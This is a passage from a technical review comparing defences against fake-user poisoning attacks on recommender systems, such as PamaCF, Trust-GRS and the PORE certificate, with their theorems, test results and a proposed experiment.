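Results on Yelp data were similar, except that PamaCF reduced the success of the DP attack by only 39%. Some other defences made attacks more successful. Without a defence, the Rev attack on LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, put a target item in the top 50 recommendations of 1.76% of Yelp users. VAT lowered this to 0.93%, but a method that removes noisy interactions raised it to 5.97%.

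Most of these attacks were not designed to get around the defence. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the DP attack to VAT, which raised the attack's success rate from 0.028% to 0.033%. They say VAT performs better against the adapted attack, though only its margin over the best competing defence improved. The adapted attack's success rate was still only a sixth of that of the ordinary DP attack against the undefended model. But they tested only one adapted attack on one dataset, and could not adapt the Rev attack because it depends too closely on the loss function.

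### What the theory proves

Zhang and colleagues support PamaCF with theorems about a recommender that has only one item. Each user either likes the item (r = 1) or dislikes it (r = −1). User vectors start scattered around r × ū, where ū is a fixed vector. The item's vector v starts as an average of the users' vectors, after the vectors of users who dislike the item are multiplied by −1. The model predicts that a user likes the item if the dot product of their vectors is positive.

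In this setting, the theorems show that, after some ordinary training, one more epoch of adversarial training leaves a lower probability of a wrong prediction than one more ordinary epoch. The same is true after an attacker has added fake users, as long as no number in a fake user's vector exceeds a fixed limit. The theorems also require ū to be long compared with the scatter of the user vectors, and ε to stay below a limit that depends on the length of the user's vector.

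The reason becomes clear from how one training step changes the user's vector. With learning rate η, an ordinary step changes u to u + ηrv. It follows from their loss function that an adversarial step changes it to

(1 − ηλε/‖u‖) × u + (1 + λ) × ηrv.

Adversarial training therefore shrinks the old vector and moves it further towards the correct prediction. The shrinkage depends on ε divided by ‖u‖, so the perturbation can be larger for a longer vector before the factor in front of u reaches zero. This is why PamaCF sets perturbation sizes by vector length.

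However, the extra movement does not depend on the perturbation. If ε were zero, the adversarial loss would be 1 + λ times the ordinary loss, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the perturbation rather than from bigger steps.

Two further theorems give an upper and a lower bound on how much the error falls from one epoch to the next, and both bounds rise with ε. This makes it plausible that a larger ε reduces the error more, but does not prove it, because the actual reduction could lie anywhere between the bounds. The experiments are better evidence. With λ fixed at 1, raising ρ from 0.1 improved both accuracy and robustness, and accuracy was highest with ρ between 0.7 and 0.9.

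### Why this is not a certificate

The theorems compare the errors of two training methods but don't bound either one, so a model could have a lower error than its competitor under every attack and still recommend mostly useless items. The error is also a probability over random starting vectors, whereas a certificate has to hold for the platform's actual data. The theorems also cover only one item, so there is no recommendation list to certify.

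The min-max objective does not supply the missing guarantee either. Turning it into a certificate would require two proofs that adversarial training does not provide. The first is that e fake users cannot move the vectors further than some distance, and the second is that no list changes by more than a stated amount within that distance. The method by Sosnin and colleagues calculates limits of the first kind, but they might be too wide to be useful for recommenders. Adversarial training also calculates its loss on the poisoned data, so even a perfect solution would partly fit the fake users' ratings.

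Xu, Wu and Lian (2023) prove another theorem that is easy to mistake for a certificate in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*. Before making recommendations for a user, their method finds the k users with the most similar vectors and trains the model a little more on their data. Xu and colleagues expect few of these neighbours to be fake, so the extra training should weaken the attack's influence on the user.

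They prove that the extra training brings the loss on the neighbours' data close to its minimum. But this doesn't limit the effect of an attack, because some neighbours may be fake, and the method selects them using vectors from the poisoned model. If half were fake, the theorem would guarantee a good fit to half-fake data. The proof also assumes a convex loss, so that training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Matrix factorisation and neural networks don't meet this condition.

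### Reducing the weight of suspicious users

Graph recommenders like LightGCN need a different kind of protection. They compute a user's vector from the vectors of the items the user has interacted with, and an item's vector from those of its users. Repeating this several times spreads information through the graph, including that from fake users. Many newer models add contrastive learning, which trains the model to keep each user's or item's vector similar when the graph changes slightly, and different from all the others. Contrastive learning can help the items that fake users promote get onto more recommendation lists.

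*Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that estimates which users and items are suspicious and gives them less weight. It relies on the observation that models learn fake users' data faster than genuine data, probably because there are few fake users and they resemble each other. The method works like this:

1. Train for five epochs and select the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss.
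2. Score the items these users have interacted with using PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. Items with more links to the selected users get higher scores.
3. Rescale the scores to between 0 and 1, and treat them as the probability that an item is an attacker's target. Items outside the selection get 0.
4. Estimate the probability that each user in the whole dataset is fake by averaging the probabilities of that user's items.
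5. Train the recommender with less weight on suspicious users and items, and change the contrastive learning so that it separates suspicious data from the rest.

Mu and colleagues tested twelve attacks on three datasets, with 5% fake users and five unpopular targets. On MovieLens-1M, attacks on an undefended LightGCN put targets into the top 50 for 0.04% to 0.29% of users. Models with contrastive learning were far more vulnerable, with hit rates of up to 9.5%. With the new method, the reported hit rate was zero for every attack and dataset.

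Those zeros depend on a threshold. Items whose probability of being a target is above it are treated as certain targets, and all others are treated as genuine. Without the threshold, three of the strongest attacks partly succeeded on MovieLens-1M. A threshold of 0.6 stopped them all, but lower thresholds reduced recommendation accuracy by up to 31% under the strongest attack. A platform would have to choose the threshold without knowing which attack it faces.

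The method may also work less well against fewer fake users. It selects 0.5% of users, which is about 30 accounts on MovieLens-1M. When 5% of users are fake, there are about 300 of them, more than enough to fill this group. If the attacker has only three accounts, at least 27 of the 30 selected users must be genuine, and the most common items among them would probably be popular films. The rescaling in step 3 always gives the highest-scoring item a probability of 1, so the method could treat a popular film as the target and overlook the real one. Mu and colleagues found that recommendations hardly suffered on clean data, but that does not show that the method would catch three fake users. They also observed that models learn fake data faster when there is more of it, which suggests that a small attack would be harder to spot.

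An attacker who knows the method could also design fake users that models learn as slowly as they learn genuine ones. Mu and colleagues plan to study such attacks.

### A newer attack on the same defences

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, by a different group, tests APT and PamaCF. Its attack, SharpAP, uses the same mathematics as adversarial training, but to strengthen an attack rather than a defense. The attacker trains a substitute for the platform's recommender, because the real one is secret. The attacker then perturbs the substitute's parameters in the direction that makes the attack least effective, and improves the fake ratings against this perturbed model. Fake ratings that still work on the perturbed model are more likely to work on the real recommender.

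The test used only the five-star ratings in MovieLens-1M and added 1% fake users, about 60 accounts. Each could interact with at most 38 films, the average for genuine users in the filtered data. The table gives the percentage of genuine users who had at least one of five target films in their top ten. The researchers added SharpAP to an existing attack called RevAdv. The values without an attack are approximate because they were calculated from the percentage increases reported for RevAdv.

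| Recommender | No attack | SharpAP, no defence | SharpAP, APT | SharpAP, PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | about 1.1 | 1.81 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| LightGCN | about 1.5 | 2.59 | 2.53 | 2.16 |

With BPR, about 65 people had a target film in their top ten without an attack. The attack raised that number to about 109, and PamaCF reduced it to about 88. PamaCF removed roughly half of the attack's effect for BPR and about 40% for LightGCN, while APT removed about 37% for BPR and 6% for LightGCN. These estimates assume that, without an attack, the defences would not have changed how often people saw the target films.

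PamaCF also removed about half of the attack's effect on BPR, and 38% on LightGCN, when the attack promoted popular films only to women. These results are clearly weaker than most of PamaCF's results on Gowalla, although the datasets and targets differ too. SharpAP was not designed specifically to defeat PamaCF, so an attack designed to do so might be more effective.

### Attack sizes

Robust training and certificates have mostly been studied at different attack sizes. Tests of robust training typically use 1% to 5% fake users, while PORE's guarantees on MovieLens-1M, at its default settings, disappear well before fake users reach 1%.

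The low-budget attack by Mao and colleagues is within the range that PORE can certify. On MovieLens-1M it used one and three fake accounts, not three and six, because Mao and colleagues calculated the budgets from the half of the users whose data the attacker could see. The next table compares the tested attack sizes with the best PORE could do, assuming samples of 500 users, perfect agreement between models and no sampling error. The third column is for one vote per model and the last is for ten.

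| Fake accounts on MovieLens-1M | Tested by | Films out of ten that PORE could certify | Could PORE keep a target off a list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mao and colleagues | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | Mao and colleagues | 8 | Yes |
| 60 | *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* | 0 | No |
| About 300 | Mu and colleagues | 0 | No |

It is doubtful that one fake account had any effect on MovieLens-1M. In one recommender, the share of targeted users who saw the film in their top 20 rose from 5.82% to 6.20% with one fake account, and from 5.36% to 6.51% in a separate test with three. The two shares before the attack differ by more than the 0.38-point increase from one account, so that increase could be due to chance. The increase from three accounts is harder to attribute to chance.

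The effect was clearer on Amazon book data, where the smaller attack used five accounts. It reached 0.38% of a targeted group with similar tastes, which was probably four people out of about 1,050, judging by the rounding of the published percentages. When the attack targeted a random third of all users instead, five accounts reached only 0.01%.

Mao and colleagues tested their attack against detectors but not against robust training. One simple detector scored users by how often the items in their profiles occur together. With ten fake accounts, it rated a fake user as more suspicious than a genuine one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The attackers could lower this to 61% by putting both the target and the trigger item in only 30% of the fake profiles, but this also reduced the share of people reached from 0.74% to 0.40%.

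A certificate is therefore most useful against small attacks like these, which detectors find difficult and which tests of robust training usually leave out.

### Promotion and accuracy

The two kinds of defence also measure success differently. PORE guarantees that some good recommendations will survive any attack, while tests of robust training mostly measure how many people see a promoted item. A defence can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If an attack replaced nine of the ten items on every list with worthless ones but left out the item it was meant to promote, a promotion test would score the attack as a complete failure. Conversely, PORE's guarantee can hold even when a promoted item takes one of the unguaranteed places on a list.

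Tests of robust training report accuracy under attack, which is the closest match to certified precision and recall. On Gowalla, the undefended model found 11.35% of held-out places in its top 20 without an attack and 10.70% under the Rev attack. PamaCF found 13.48% without an attack and 13.61% under Rev. But all four attacks were designed to promote particular places, so their small effect on accuracy is weak evidence about what an attacker could do by trying to make recommendations worse in general.

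PORE's certified recall on MovieLens-100k falls by 71% with three fake users, but this does not show that PORE is less robust than PamaCF. PORE's figure allows for the largest loss that any attack by those users could cause, whereas PamaCF's accuracy was measured after particular attacks with a different aim.

A fair comparison would use the same measure for both. For promotion, one could compare PORE's upper limit on the number of people who see a target with the number reached by the best known attack on PamaCF. But with PORE's default of one vote per model, that limit would be everyone.

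### Accuracy and cost without an attack

Robust training often improves recommendations even when nobody attacks. On clean data, PamaCF found 19% more held-out items than ordinary matrix factorisation on Gowalla, 11% more on Yelp and 8% more on the news dataset MIND. A likely reason is that perturbations stop the model from fitting its training data too closely.

Some of the reported improvement may come from weak baselines. On Gowalla, the undefended model's NDCG, a measure that gives more credit to relevant items near the top of a list, was 7.16% on clean data but 8.19% under the Rev attack. Fake users promoting unpopular places should not improve the ranking by 14%, so the model without an attack could probably have been trained better. PamaCF's score of 10.94% is 53% higher than the undefended model's score on clean data, but only 34% higher than its score under attack.

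PORE's voting leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, but the tests of it used other datasets, so they don't show which approach gives better recommendations.

The difference in computation is much larger. Each update in adversarial training needs one calculation to find the perturbation and two more for the ordinary and perturbed parts of the adjustment, so it takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the defences they tested took several hours per experiment on a single graphics card. At its default settings on MovieLens-1M, PORE needs thousands of times the computation of one ordinary training run.

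A platform could combine the two approaches by using PamaCF to train PORE's base recommenders, because PORE's proof holds for any base algorithm. The certificate would become stronger if this made the base recommenders agree more often, and an attacker might also find it harder to change the votes of those whose training data includes fake users. But training would take about three times as long as with ordinary base recommenders, and PamaCF's tests used tens of thousands of users, not samples of 500.

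### How to measure the gap

Jia and colleagues calculated PORE's guarantees but did not attack its vote, so their results don't show how accurate it would be under a real attack. The tests of VAT, PamaCF, Trust-GRS and SharpAP do not include a certified recommender.

An experiment could fill this gap by comparing four systems on MovieLens-1M: ordinary BPR, BPR with PamaCF, PORE with BPR as its base algorithm, and PORE with PamaCF. All four would use the same data split and recommend lists of ten films. Each could be tested with 0, 1, 3, 10, 27 and 60 fake users, to cover low-budget attacks, PORE's limit of 27 and the usual attack size of 1%.

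Each system would need its own attacks, designed by someone who knows how it works. For PORE, the attacker would know the sample size but not which users end up in which sample. The attacker could train many models on random groups of 499 genuine users and one fake one, then adjust the fake ratings until as many of these models as possible recommend the wrong films. A fake user makes up 0.2% of such a group, twelve times the share in the full dataset, but appears in only about 8% of the samples. It isn't obvious whether sampling makes PORE easier or harder to attack than a single model.

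The researchers would also have to run two kinds of attack. One would try to remove as many held-out films as possible from people's recommendation lists, because PORE's certificate limits that kind of damage. The other would promote a single film, as most tests of robust training do.

Attacking PORE would take less computation than certifying it. Researchers would compute the certificate once, from 100,000 models trained on clean data. PORE's accuracy barely depends on the number of models, so 1,000 might be enough to compare attacks, with more used for the final measurements. They could also reuse models whose samples contain no fake users. With three fake users, only about 23% of the models would need retraining for each new attack, but with 60, almost all would.

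The main graph would plot precision against the number of fake users, with a line for each system and the certified values beneath the two PORE lines. If measured precision fell below the certified value by more than sampling error could explain, the proof or the code would contain a mistake. If measured precision were far above the certified value, either the proof would be too pessimistic or the attacks would be too weak.

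The researchers could help tell these apart by replacing BPR with an artificial base algorithm that treats fake ratings as instructions about what to recommend. A good attack on this version should bring each user's list down to about the guaranteed minimum. If it did while the best attacks on BPR had little effect, most of the gap would probably come from the proof's assumption that one fake user completely controls a model.
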